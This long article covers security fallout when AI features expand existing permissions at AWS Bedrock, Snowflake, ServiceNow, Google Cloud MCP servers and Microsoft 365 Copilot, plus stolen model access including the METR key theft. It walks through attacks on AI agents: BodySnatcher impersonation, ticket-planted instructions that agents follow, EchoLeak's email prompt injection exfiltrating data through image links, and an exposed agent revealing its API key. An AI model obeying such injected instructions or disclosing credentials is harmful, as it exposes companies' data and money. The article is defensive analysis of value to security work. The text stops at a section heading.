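A company can restrict which models its staff use by listing the ones it forbids (a block-list) or the ones it permits (an allow-list). It can apply either list to all its accounts with a service control policy, an organization-level rule that limits what those accounts can do.

On November 24, 2025, AWS added Claude Opus 4.5 to Bedrock. Suppose two companies had both submitted Anthropic's form, and both gave their developers AmazonBedrockFullAccess. The first company denied all DeepSeek models. The second denied every model except Amazon's Nova family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their developers would have got these results:

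| Model | Company with the block-list | Company with the allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Works | Works |
| Existing DeepSeek model | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on its launch day | Works | Refused |
| Nova model that launches later | Works | Works |
| DeepSeek model that launches later | Refused | Refused |

Opus 4.5 became available at the first company without anyone there deciding to use it, because it was not on a list the company wrote before the model came out. The second company has a smaller version of the same problem. Its entry for Nova ends in a wildcard, so it will include any later Nova model, whatever that model costs or can do. To avoid this, the company would have to name each version.

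Before October 15, the block-list would have been adequate, because Opus 4.5 would have stayed off in both companies until someone activated it. The list of activated models served as an allow-list without anyone having to write one. When AWS removed the activation step, the first company's policy began to let new models through, even though its text had not changed.

AWS recommends the allow-list and calls listing blocked models impractical, because the customer would have to keep adding new ones. Organizations could use the allow-list only because AWS had recently added `NotResource`, which means "everything except these", to service control policies.

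Allow-lists also take work, because someone has to approve every new model. A mistake in the list can stop a program that should run, though people notice such mistakes quickly, as the customer on the support forum did. AWS's own sample can cause this problem because it denies every Bedrock action on everything except the Nova models. Taken literally, that includes actions on things that aren't models, such as the filters Bedrock calls guardrails. The sample in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* denies only the two actions that run models.

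An allow-list can also miss a whole service. The permissions for `bedrock-mantle` begin with `bedrock-mantle:`, so a rule about `bedrock:*` doesn't apply to them. According to Sonrai Security's *5 AWS AI Controls Every Security Team Should Have*, a company has to write a separate condition to restrict models there. If its allow-list mentions only `bedrock:` actions, AWS's edit probably lets staff with AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess use `bedrock-mantle` to run models the list was meant to block.

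### How much the old step protected

AWS defends the change by arguing that existing restrictions still hold, because any model a company had blocked through IAM or service control policies remains blocked. It also argues that Bedrock now works like other AWS services, which rely on the standard permission system and have no separate page for switching on access.

The first argument is true of policies that deny the use of a model, but not for companies that kept models off by controlling who could activate them. AWS tells customers who relied on the Model Access page to switch to IAM and service control policies, and until they finish switching, they have less protection than before.

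The second argument is better. A customer who has to check two places for a model's restrictions can easily misread one, and a single system is simpler to audit. But unlike a storage service, Bedrock gets a new product every few weeks, often from another company and under another licence.

The best evidence for AWS predates the change. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's credentials to run AI models at that person's expense. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by the security company Sysdig, reports that thieves at first used only models that an account had already activated, but had begun activating others themselves. They checked which models were active and then called `PutFoundationModelEntitlement`. One log entry shows a successful call for a model from the company AI21. Sysdig concluded that activation "should not be considered a security measure."

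That conclusion holds for the credentials in the study, but not for all credentials. The thieves could activate a model only because the stolen credential had permission to do so. Such a credential belongs in the first two rows of the table of identities, where the October change made little difference. A thief who stole the email-sorting program's key in 2024 would have got one cheap model and no way to activate another. AWS removed the activation step for both kinds of credential. The step had been a weak barrier against thieves with a powerful credential, but it worked well against those whose credential could run any model and activate none.

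Sysdig's logs also contain thieves' attempts to submit the use-case form, which failed because the requests contained no form data. These failures are weak evidence that the form stops anyone, since a thief only has to fill it in.

Model activation also served as an alarm. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, treats it as a possible sign of theft. The rule also watches for the use-case form and new licence agreements, but the retired activation call can no longer trigger an alert. Security teams now have to spot the theft among ordinary requests to run models, which is harder in an account that makes thousands of them a day.

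There seems to be no public report of a loss caused by the October change. A victim might not recognize such a loss, because the bill would look the same whether the thief or AWS had activated the model.

### Snowflake's default for every user

At AWS, a new user starts with no permissions, so an administrator has to grant some before the user can run a model. By contrast, Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data in the cloud, lets all users in an account call its AI functions by default, according to its *Privileges and model access for Cortex AI Functions*. Every user automatically has a role called PUBLIC, and Snowflake attaches the necessary permissions to that role. A user account that a company created years ago so that a reporting tool could read one table therefore has those permissions too.

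In February 2026 Snowflake added the USE AI FUNCTIONS permission, which lets administrators control who may call its Cortex AI Functions. It also granted this permission to PUBLIC, according to Snowflake's *USE AI FUNCTIONS account privilege for Cortex AI Functions* (2026), so access stays the same until an administrator revokes it. Even then, anyone with the older permission can still call two of the functions, which combine or summarize many rows of data.

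Some of Snowflake's AI features are off by default, including Document AI, which users can access only if an administrator grants it. But in 2026 Snowflake gave the PUBLIC role permission to run scheduled agent tasks, which no role had previously held by default. Snowflake describes this as an "additive change" that "reduces onboarding friction". Unlike AWS in October 2025, it changed the permissions themselves, and it gave this one even to users whose administrators had never granted them anything related to AI.

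## ServiceNow's chatbot interface after it could run AI agents

The changes at Google, Amazon and Snowflake mostly gave existing credentials access to more models. ServiceNow connected AI agents to a chat interface that outside programs had been able to use since 2020. The company sells cloud software that large organizations use to run their help desks, where employees report a broken laptop or ask for access to a system. Each customer has its own copy, called an instance, with its own users and records.

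In 2025, a stranger could send instructions to a ServiceNow instance in an employee's name, and an AI agent would carry them out. The stranger needed only the employee's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) and called it BodySnatcher.

### The scripted chatbot

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches an employee's request to a "topic" and starts it. A topic is a workflow for one task, such as filing a ticket or resetting a password, and it can only take the paths its developer wrote.

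Many employees would rather ask for help in Slack or Microsoft Teams than log in to ServiceNow. The Virtual Agent API lets these programs pass messages to the chatbot. They all send messages to the same web address, and each message includes an identifier for its connection. ServiceNow then looks up that connection's settings, which determine how to read the message and authenticate the sender. According to ServiceNow, the chatbot sends its answer in a separate message to an address the customer has set up in advance.

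ServiceNow has to establish which program is calling and which employee is typing. The program can prove its identity with a fixed secret, which works like a password. It identifies the employee by passing along an email address, and ServiceNow treats the conversation as coming from the account with that address. ServiceNow (2020) explained this "auto-linking" in a customer guide and said that email was the only way to match an account. According to ServiceNow, fixed secrets and auto-linking were among the main features of an early version of the interface.

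So ServiceNow relied on the program to identify the employee. That is reasonable if Slack has already signed the employee in and nobody else has the secret, but anyone who obtains the secret can supply any email address.

### What the agents application added

ServiceNow introduced the Now Assist AI Agents application in its Xanadu release, according to its *Now Assist AI agents release notes*. Unlike a topic, an agent plans its own steps.

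Version 5.0.24 of the application added connections to the chat interface so that other companies' AI agents could send work to ServiceNow's own, using a standard called the agent-to-agent protocol. AppOmni found two faults in these connections. They used the same unchanging secret in every customer's instance, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer where the connections were active. They also matched users by email address alone, without asking for a second proof of identity such as a code from the employee's phone.

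The application also made the agents reachable through the chat interface. ServiceNow had built a separate entrance for outside agents, which required the caller to log in to a ServiceNow account. The software then converted each request into the chatbot's format and placed it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. The older chat interface could start the same topic without that login.

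Customers could not open this topic in ServiceNow's design tool, so they had little chance of noticing the route. An agent could run outside testing if it was active and the user had the necessary permissions. According to AppOmni, people generally believed that someone also had to deploy it to a chat channel with AI features enabled. An administrator could therefore leave an agent active but undeployed and wrongly assume that nobody could reach it.

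### From a false name to an administrator's account

AppOmni judged the risk from the two identity faults alone "relatively minimal." It thought an attacker could at most message a human support worker in someone else's name, perhaps to ask for a new account for a contractor. This would work only if the customer's chatbot could hand conversations to a person, and the attacker would never see the reply, because it went to the preset address.

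That may be slightly generous to ServiceNow, since some customers may have written topics that do harm without needing a reply. But an attacker would have had to find such a topic at each company.

Once the interface could run agents, the attacker no longer needed to fool a support worker or find a badly designed topic. The application came with example agents, including a Record Management agent that could create records in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records, so this agent could create an administrator.

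Costello demonstrated this without logging in. He posed as an administrator and had the agent create a user and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logged in with full control of the instance.

The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record, because ServiceNow had set the tool to "supervised" mode. Its question went to the preset address, where Costello could not see it, but he could guess that the agent was waiting and send his approval anyway. Supervision failed because the approval came through the same conversation as the request, so anyone who could impersonate the administrator to make the request could also approve it.

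ServiceNow identified the attacker to the agent as an administrator, so the agent followed the attacker's instructions, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) quotes Costello calling BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date". Costello's employer, AppOmni, sells software for monitoring ServiceNow's agents. The description exaggerates the part AI played. The model gave the attacker the power to act, but the break-in itself relied on a shared password and an unchecked email address.

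### A fix in a week, publication in January

Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on October 30 for most of the instances it hosts, emailed its customers, and gave updates to those who run the software themselves. The company changed the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent.

The public learned of the flaw much later. ServiceNow's first notice appeared on a customer-only portal, The Stack reported, and its public advisory followed on January 12, 2026, two days before AppOmni planned to publish its own account. ServiceNow told Costello that it had waited to give customers with their own installations time to update. That justifies some delay, because publishing the details early would have helped attackers more than customers who had not yet updated.

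The vulnerability scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official catalogue entry. It affected these versions:

| Product | Affected versions | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents, older line | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17 | 5.1.18 |
| Now Assist AI Agents, newer line | 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API, older line | Up to 3.15.1 | 3.15.2 |
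| Virtual Agent API, newer line | 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 4.0.4 |

These are AppOmni's figures. The catalogue entry starts the range for the agents application slightly later, at 5.0.26.

ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US government's cybersecurity agency also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on January 14. No victim or loss has become public. But misuse would have been hard to spot, because the instance attributed an attacker's requests to the impersonated employee. An unexpected new administrator account would have been a clearer sign.

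### An old interface and a new flaw

This case resembles Tymshare's compiler, which became dangerous when the staff let it write to its own directory. The chat interface accepted the same kind of message before and after the agents were added, but afterwards a message could do far more. Unlike the compiler's original code, the new connections were insecure from the start.

| Part of the attack | Older than the agents application? |
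|---|---|
| A chat interface open to outside programs | Yes |
| Fixed secrets for connections | Yes |
| Matching employees by email alone | Yes |
| One secret for all customers | No |
| A topic that starts agents | No |
| An example agent that can create any record | No |

The shared secret was a new flaw and would have been a mistake in any product. Email matching was an old design that depended on keeping each connection's secret private, so the shared secret made the attack possible at many companies. The last two rows list new agent capabilities behind an old interface. These capabilities turned a phishing risk at each company into full control.

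The catalogue entry describes one user impersonating another, but ServiceNow classified the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the problem with the agent better than the problem with the identity check.

The Stack reports that ServiceNow reused a credential from the old chatbot. In AppOmni's more detailed account, the secret belonged to the new connections. If AppOmni is right, the attack did not use a credential that had gained power since a customer created it years earlier.

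Such credentials may have existed. Suppose a company connected Slack to the chatbot in 2021, using its own secret and matching users by email, and installed the agents application in 2025. If the Slack connection could then start agents, its secret would have gained power without anyone changing it, which is silent privilege expansion in the strict sense. AppOmni's description of the route suggests that this was possible, but Costello's demonstration used one of the new connections. A thief would have had to steal that company's secret, which would not have worked at any other company.

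### Tickets that give orders to agents

AppOmni had published a related finding in November 2025 that fits the pattern more closely, although ServiceNow did not treat it as a vulnerability. The old interface in this case was the help-desk ticket. In AppOmni's test, a user with few permissions could create tickets but could not read other people's. The user wrote instructions in a ticket's description telling any agent that read it to copy the contents of another ticket into this one, or to find another agent that could do so if it couldn't do it itself.

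An administrator later asked an agent to categorize the ticket. That agent could only read and summarize tickets, so it recruited the Record Management agent, which read the other ticket and copied its contents into the first one. The user who had planted the instructions could then read the copied contents. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Three defaults made this possible. The standard language model supported "agent discovery", which let agents find and call one another. ServiceNow also automatically put agents deployed to the same chatbot on the same team, and made each agent discoverable when someone published it.

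The agents normally ran with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator rather than the user who wrote the ticket. The user had the same permission to write tickets as when only people read them. As with Tymshare's compiler, a program carried out the user's instructions with a more powerful party's authority. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider.

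The attack has limits that BodySnatcher did not have. The attacker needs an account or some other way to put text into a record, and then has to wait for a more privileged user to run an agent on it. The agents' tools must also be able to act without approval. AppOmni therefore recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. Supervision is much more useful here than in BodySnatcher, because the real administrator sees the request. If she asked the agent to categorize one ticket and it tries to copy text from another, she has a chance to stop it. AppOmni also recommends separate teams, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot call one with powerful tools.

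ServiceNow replied that its agents were working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello agreed that the behaviour was intended, but found that alarming. It "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior," he said in comments quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Google had also first said that the behaviour of the Maps keys was intended. ServiceNow's position is easier to defend, because agents are more useful if they can pass work to one another. But customers who accepted the defaults may not have known that they had created a team of agents.

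### Approving and retiring agents

AppOmni considers the October repair a fix for one instance of a wider problem, because customers can build equally powerful agents and connect them just as carelessly. It recommends a second proof of identity whenever an outside program links a user to an account. This requires both changing the setting and having the script that does the linking carry out the check. The check would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. Requiring employees to sign in through the company's central login would not have been enough, because an attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins.

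AppOmni also advises companies to approve agents before deployment and to retire those they no longer need. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, a tool for overseeing AI systems, can require approval from a designated "AI steward". It also lists agents unused for more than 90 days, which administrators can deactivate or delete.

An approval process for agents that employees build would have missed the Record Management agent, which came with the application. Retiring unused agents would have worked better, because deactivating this one would have stopped the attack Costello demonstrated, though perhaps not a version that used another agent. Costello told The Stack that customers should keep an inventory of their agents and what each can do, but also that their hands are "quite tied" when the flaw is in the vendor's product. An inventory would have listed the agent but would not have revealed the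 shared secret.

In December 2025, ServiceNow introduced role masking, which limits an agent to some of the roles held by the person who starts it, according to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee. If the agent's builder leaves out the administrator role, the agent cannot use that role even when an administrator starts it. That should limit the damage from both of AppOmni's attacks. Rules about who may start an agent would have done less against BodySnatcher, because the attacker impersonated someone with permission.

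ServiceNow also allowed access by default to any agent that had none of those rules. ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* acknowledges that the new types of access rule "default to allow access, expanding the platform attack surface." New instances now refuse access unless a rule permits it. Existing customers do not get this protection when they upgrade, and their administrators have to opt in, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*. The old setting keeps agents that predate the access rules running, so the companies that adopted agents first are the most likely to still have it.

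## AI tools that use permissions people already hold: Google Cloud and Microsoft 365

ServiceNow's agents could do things that its old chatbot could not. The AI tools that Google Cloud and Microsoft 365 have added can read or change only what the person or program using them already could. But the tools make those permissions much easier to use, and an outsider can sometimes influence how the model uses them.

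### Google's MCP servers

Google hosts MCP tool servers for its own products. For example, a customer can connect Claude or ChatGPT to BigQuery and ask about last month's sales without writing a database query.

Google released the first of these servers as a preview on December 10, 2025. At first, customers had to turn on each product's server separately, and a setup guide by Vermorel gives the command for BigQuery. Google removed this step on March 17, 2026, as Amazon had done for Bedrock's models five months earlier. According to Google Cloud's release notes, the servers are now available by default in any project with a supported product enabled.

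Google made this change while the servers were still in preview, six weeks before their general release on May 1. In *50+ fully managed MCP servers now available for Google Cloud services*, Nagarajan and Gong (2026) described every Google Cloud service as "MCP-enabled by default". Google automatically enables BigQuery in new projects, along with its MCP server, according to Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server*.

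Google announced the change in the release notes on February 17, giving customers who read them four weeks' notice. Customers can follow the notes through a feed reader. It is unclear whether Google also emailed them.

The same announcement ended an organization-wide allow-list that let a company choose which products' MCP servers its staff could use. Companies could not start using the feature after February 17, and Google Cloud's *Organization policy control of MCP servers deprecation* confirms that Google shut it down on March 17 for companies that already had a list. A company that had allowed only BigQuery and missed the announcement therefore lost its restriction on the same day the other servers became available by default.

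### Two permissions for every call

An enabled server does nothing until someone connects an agent to it, and then each call has to pass two checks. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that the caller needs the `mcp.tools.call` permission as well as the usual permission for the underlying data. For example, an agent's request for a BigQuery dataset's description fails if the caller has only one of the two permissions.

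Both checks test the caller's permissions, so an analyst who cannot open the payroll table in BigQuery cannot open it through an agent either. This avoids the mistake at Tymshare, where the compiler could use its own authority to carry out a customer's request.

The standard roles MCP Admin and MCP Tool User both include `mcp.tools.call`, and according to Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management*, a caller must have the Tool User role. The much broader Owner and Editor roles may also include the permission, but Google Cloud's list of MCP roles mentions neither. The BigQuery guide says that people who have just created a project already have the permissions they need, and such people are normally Owners. This suggests that Owner includes the permission, though the sentence looks like standard wording that Google uses in many guides. If Editor includes it too, any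 program that a company made an Editor years ago could call MCP tools from March 17.

The Tool User role shows a clearer expansion because it covers every MCP server in a project. Suppose a company gave a reporting agent this role in January 2026, when only BigQuery's server was on. The agent's account could also read files in Cloud Storage, because a backup script used the same account. After March 17, the January grant would also have covered the Cloud Storage server as soon as Google offered one. The account could already read those files, but the language model could now choose which ones to read, when previously only a fixed script did.

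An administrator can prevent this by adding a condition to the role. SecurityBrief describes Google's example of an account that can reach only BigQuery's server, and a stricter example in which the account can use only two named tools. Administrators have been able to limit access by tool name only since July 2.

### Keeping agents out

Google Cloud's *Enable or disable MCP servers* explains how to enable a product, but gives no separate way to disable its MCP server. Disabling the product would stop the agents, along with everyone else who uses it. Administrators who want to block only the agents have to write a deny policy, a rule that overrides whatever permissions people hold. Google's examples include these:

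| What the policy denies | What agents can still do through Google's servers |
|---|---|
| Every tool call | Nothing |
| Every tool that is not read-only | Read data, but not change or delete it |
| Every service except one | Use that service's tools |
| Every AI application except one | Use the tools through that application |

The third policy comes closest to the old allow-list, and it also blocks servers that Google adds later. However, conditions of this kind do not work for the Resource Manager server, which may therefore remain open. Resource Manager is the service that organizes a company's projects. Administrators have to set rules about services or tools from the command line, because Google's web console does not offer them.

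A larger gap is that these policies apply only to MCP servers that Google hosts. Developers can run an MCP server on their own computers and connect it to BigQuery with their ordinary permissions. Google's BigQuery guide suggests this to people who lack permission to use the hosted server. Google Cloud also warns that agents that write code generally run with all their user's privileges, so they may not need an MCP server at all.

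A ban on `mcp.tools.call` blocks only one of the ways an agent can reach the data. To keep an agent from reading a table, an administrator has to make sure the identity the agent uses cannot read it. Google recommends giving each agent its own identity with few permissions. It also offers principal access boundaries, which limit the resources an identity can reach, but a boundary on an employee's identity restricts the employee as well as her agent.

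Because developers can easily bypass the hosted servers, the best argument for Google's change is that it could lead more of them to use those servers, where their companies can supervise more of what agents do. When an agent uses BigQuery through the hosted server, Google checks its MCP permission and BigQuery labels each query it runs. An agent that uses a local server on a developer's laptop skips the MCP permission check. The argument would be stronger if Google had also turned on Model Armor, its filter for malicious prompts, by default, but it stays off until the customer sets it up.

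### A query tool that can delete data

The most powerful tool on BigQuery's server is `execute_sql`. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, it can run any SQL query BigQuery supports, including ones that delete data.

`execute_sql` probably could not change data at first. A tool catalogue from the software company Speakeasy describes it as limited to SELECT statements, which read data, and rules out inserting, updating or deleting. Vermorel's guide lists five BigQuery tools. Google now lists a sixth, `execute_sql_readonly`, and recommends it over `execute_sql` where possible. Google seems to have added a separate tool for reading data and allowed `execute_sql` to change it. Its release notes for MCP servers don't mention this, and the catalogue's copy of the description is undated, so the history is uncertain.

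If that is what happened, an agent that a company had approved to run `execute_sql` gained the ability to delete data under the same tool name. The user's own permissions would still have limited the damage, because an agent working for someone who can only read a table gets an error if it tries to delete data there. But many analysts can also edit the tables they work with, and those who had connected an agent to ask questions would have had reason to believe it could only read.

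Google has since added `run_bq_command`, which lets agents use BigQuery's full command-line tool, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery release notes*. Agents can use it to schedule jobs and manage permissions. `run_bq_command` belongs to a different MCP server, so a company that reviews only the BigQuery server's tools will miss it.

Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that even trusted MCP servers can "silently add new tools" to an agent. It advises customers to check the list of tools periodically or to permit only specific ones. Permitting only specific tools is safer, because with periodic checks an agent can use a new tool on the day it appears, before the next check. Neither measure would catch a change to a tool that the customer has already permitted.

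### Copilot and files shared long ago

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. When an employee asks a question, it searches for relevant passages and sends them to a language model with the question. Microsoft says the passages can come from mailboxes and from the file-sharing services SharePoint and OneDrive.

Microsoft explains in its advice for SharePoint administrators that Copilot shows employees only material they have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than they know. Suppose a manager saved a spreadsheet of salaries to SharePoint in 2019 and shared it with the whole company, because that was quicker than listing the five people who needed it. Nobody else has come across it since. An employee writing a job advertisement now asks Copilot what the company pays its senior engineers, and the answer includes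 her colleagues' names and salaries.

She could always have found the file through ordinary search, but she had no reason to look for it. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that users once had to know what to search for, whereas Copilot may bring up an overshared file in answer to a normal question about work.

Microsoft agrees that Copilot makes such files more dangerous. Its *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns that employees will discover sensitive content they should not have access to, and that an attacker who takes over one account gains "AI-assisted reconnaissance" across every document the account can reach. Intruders used to have to work out how a company names its folders and which are worth opening, but now they can ask Copilot to find sensitive documents.

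### Hiding files or fixing permissions

Some of Microsoft's controls make files harder to find, deliberately restoring some of the obscurity that Copilot removed. According to Microsoft, Restricted SharePoint Search limits what Copilot and company-wide search can reach. Microsoft also offers a setting called restricted content discovery. Neither setting removes anyone's permissions, so an employee who has a link to the salary file can still open it.

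Other controls apply to the files and their permissions. A file's owner can give it a sensitivity label that prevents Copilot from reading it. Administrators can use SharePoint Advanced Management, which Microsoft now includes with Copilot, to ask the owners of many SharePoint sites to review who has access. Microsoft's blueprint for introducing Copilot starts with an optional pilot, and its recommended actions depend on the customer's licence.

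Outside advisers disagree about whether to fix permissions first or hide sensitive content from Copilot first. Syskit calls proper permissions the "only way" to make Copilot secure, dismisses everything else as a band-aid or an extra, and says companies should never use Restricted SharePoint Search. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* recommends hiding the obvious high-risk areas first and then looking for less obvious ones, since nobody can fix the permissions of a large, old system by hand. Petri's order seems more sensible because a company can hide its payroll site in an afternoon, while reviewing thousands of other sites may take months.

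Most of the warnings come from companies that sell related products. Syskit sells software for managing Microsoft 365, and Microsoft sells both Copilot and the tools for fixing permissions before deploying it. The warnings may still be right, and Microsoft has an obvious reason to play the problem down. But none of them includes figures on how many files are overshared at a typical company, or how often employees have seen something through Copilot that they would not have found otherwise. Even a reliable count of overshared files would measure only the opportunity for harm.

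### EchoLeak

In early 2025 an outsider could have used Copilot to steal data by sending an employee a single email. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak, as Ravia described in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). The attack was a prompt injection and worked in roughly this way:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email with hidden instructions for a language model.
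2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material that seems relevant.
3. Following the instructions, the model takes sensitive information from the other material and puts it in a web address that points to the attacker's server.
4. The employee's computer requests that address, and the attacker reads the information in the server's log.

An image's address can send the data out without the employee clicking anything, because the browser requests the image automatically to display it, whereas a link sends data only when somebody follows it.

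Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions and removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers. The attack evaded both defences, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral from George Washington University.

The flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, meaning the text it had gathered for the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the public learned of it on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything. The Hacker News's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

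Nobody's permissions changed. The outsider could always email the employee, and the employee could always read the company's files. Before Copilot, the outsider would have had to persuade her by email to open and send those files. Copilot read both the email and the files, and followed the instructions in the email.

Overshared files make this kind of attack worse because Copilot can retrieve anything the employee can open. At a company with careful permissions, an email to a junior salesperson would have put the sales team's documents at risk. If half the company's files were open to everyone, the same email could have exposed the salary spreadsheet.

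Microsoft's fix blocked this particular attack, but Willison (2025) noted that researchers had already found similar ones in a dozen products, and that the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Customers can create the same combination with Google's MCP servers. Nagarajan and Gong list servers for both Gmail and company databases, and an agent connected to both will read strangers' emails while it has access to customer records.

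### Old rights that take less effort

Petri argues that Copilot is "working exactly as designed" and that companies have neglected their permissions. Google could make a similar argument, since its MCP tools only give people access to data they could already reach. On this view, a company that did not want 4,000 people to see its salaries should not have given them all permission to open the file. A curious or malicious employee could have found it in 2019, before these tools existed, and security specialists have long warned against relying on people not to look.

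But who saw the file also depended on who came across it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 of the people who could open it would come across it in a typical year. With 4,000 employees, the company should expect that to happen about once every two and a half years. If Copilot raises the chance to one in 100, it should expect 40 people a year to see the salaries. Exposure could therefore grow a hundredfold with no change to permissions. Companies put up with careless sharing partly because it rarely caused trouble.

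Before Copilot, the effort of finding a file helped protect it, but how much depended on who was looking. It hardly slowed an employee determined to find salaries, gave a company some time to catch an intruder in a stolen account, and prevented nearly all accidental discoveries. Copilot therefore probably makes the most difference for ordinary employees who mean no harm. EchoLeak fits this argument less well, because the attacker had no permission to read the files.

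Petri is right that a company that corrects the permissions on the salary file no longer has to worry about who might find it, with or without Copilot. Putting all the blame on the customer is less convincing, because the company that sold the file-sharing service also made the product that turned the old permissions into a danger. Microsoft's customers at least have to buy Copilot and decide who gets it, so they can correct permissions first. Google's customers had four weeks before the servers came on, although someone still has to connect an agent.

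### Evidence that would show a rise in harm

Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published data showing how much harm these tools have added. A large company rolling out Copilot could collect such data by giving it to a random half of its staff for three months and counting how many people in each half saw information from sensitive files they had never opened before. A higher count in the half with Copilot would show that the tool increases exposure. To show harm, the company would also have to count the consequences, such as complaints, leaks to the press or employees using what they had seen.

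BigQuery customers already have some of the necessary records, because every query from the `execute_sql` tool carries the label `goog-mcp-server: true`. A company could compare how often labelled and unlabelled queries delete data that someone then has to restore. It would need to compare similar tasks, since people may give agents easier or riskier work than they do themselves. A rise in labelled queries after March 17 would prove little, because some would come from agents that had previously used a local server.

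The most useful figure for judging whether Copilot helps intruders would be how long they take to steal data after taking over an account, compared between companies with and without Copilot. A shorter time at companies with Copilot would support Microsoft's warning about reconnaissance, especially if the logs still contained the intruders' questions to Copilot.

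## What stolen model access costs its owner

Since 2024, many intruders who take over a company's account have wanted its access to AI models rather than its documents. They can use or sell that access while the company pays for it.

A stolen credential is worth more to a thief if it can call a model. To sell a stolen customer list, a thief has to find someone who wants that company's customers, but access to a popular model is the same product no matter whose account is billed. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes.

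The owner also pays for each token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes, and newer models tend to cost more per token. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no limit on an account's tokens, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and send the bill at the end of a billing cycle. By then the thief may have used a huge number of tokens.

Stolen use can be hard to spot because the thief and the owner both send text to a model and get text back, so their requests look much alike. A jump in volume or an unfamiliar internet address can reveal the theft, but only if somebody checks for them.

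So when a model appears behind an old key like the bicycle shop's, anyone who has copied the key gains something to sell.

### The theft at METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has described one theft in unusual detail (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the app on it was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI had written it from the researcher's instructions, and a flaw in the code silently disabled the login check.

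When the check stopped working, it let everyone in. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it should have let nobody in, and the researcher would then have noticed the fault at the next login.

The server was open to the public for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching certificate transparency lists for new sites whose names suggested language models or agents. These lists are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. The attacker then asked an agent for the API key it used to call its model, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also installed a login key on the server to return later.

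Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, or nearly $29,000 a day on average. The model's developer, which METR does not name, had given METR the credits for free, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* treats the figure as the credits' commercial value, not a direct loss. The developer still had to run the models.

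This was an ordinary theft, and the key's authority did not expand. The attacker used the key to call public models, which is what METR had created it for. The case shows how long misuse can last when nobody limits a key or watches it closely.

### Three weeks without an alarm

METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner:

- Its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange errors. Large tests of unreleased models often produce messages saying that METR has exceeded its rate limit, the number of requests allowed in a given period, even when usage is not high.
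- Its internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users, so some staff could not see one of the likeliest signs of overuse.
- It was not paying for the tokens, so it had no budget to run out, and at the time it had no way to put a spending limit on keys of this type.

Few companies have all three problems at once, and a company that paid for its tokens would have received a bill. But the first problem will become more common as companies use more AI. The team in Mexico that received the $82,000 Gemini bill normally paid $180 a month, according to KPMG, so checking its usage would have revealed the theft. The attacker's requests at METR were harder to spot because they were mixed in with large experiments.

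The way METR classifies credentials may also have contributed. METR sorts data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity and puts keys for public models in the second lowest, where it tries to keep security from slowing researchers down. That is sensible for protecting secrets, because such a key reveals little. But the ranking does not account for how much a thief can spend, and by that measure the key was one of the more dangerous things the researcher had.

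METR eventually realized that no evaluation explained the increase in usage, and traced it to the researcher's server. Staff shut the server down, revoked all the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and wiped the researcher's laptop. They found no sign that the attacker had gained access to anything beyond the one key. Fixing the login alone would not have ended the theft, because the attacker already had a copy of the key.

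METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines and introduced a security review for apps that researchers make public. It also expanded its monitoring, worked to eliminate noisy alerts, and added spending alerts to keys where possible. The review should make a similar leak less likely, and the spending alerts should help METR stop any future theft sooner, though somebody still has to recognize that the spending didn't come from an experiment.

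### Jet Night and the resale market

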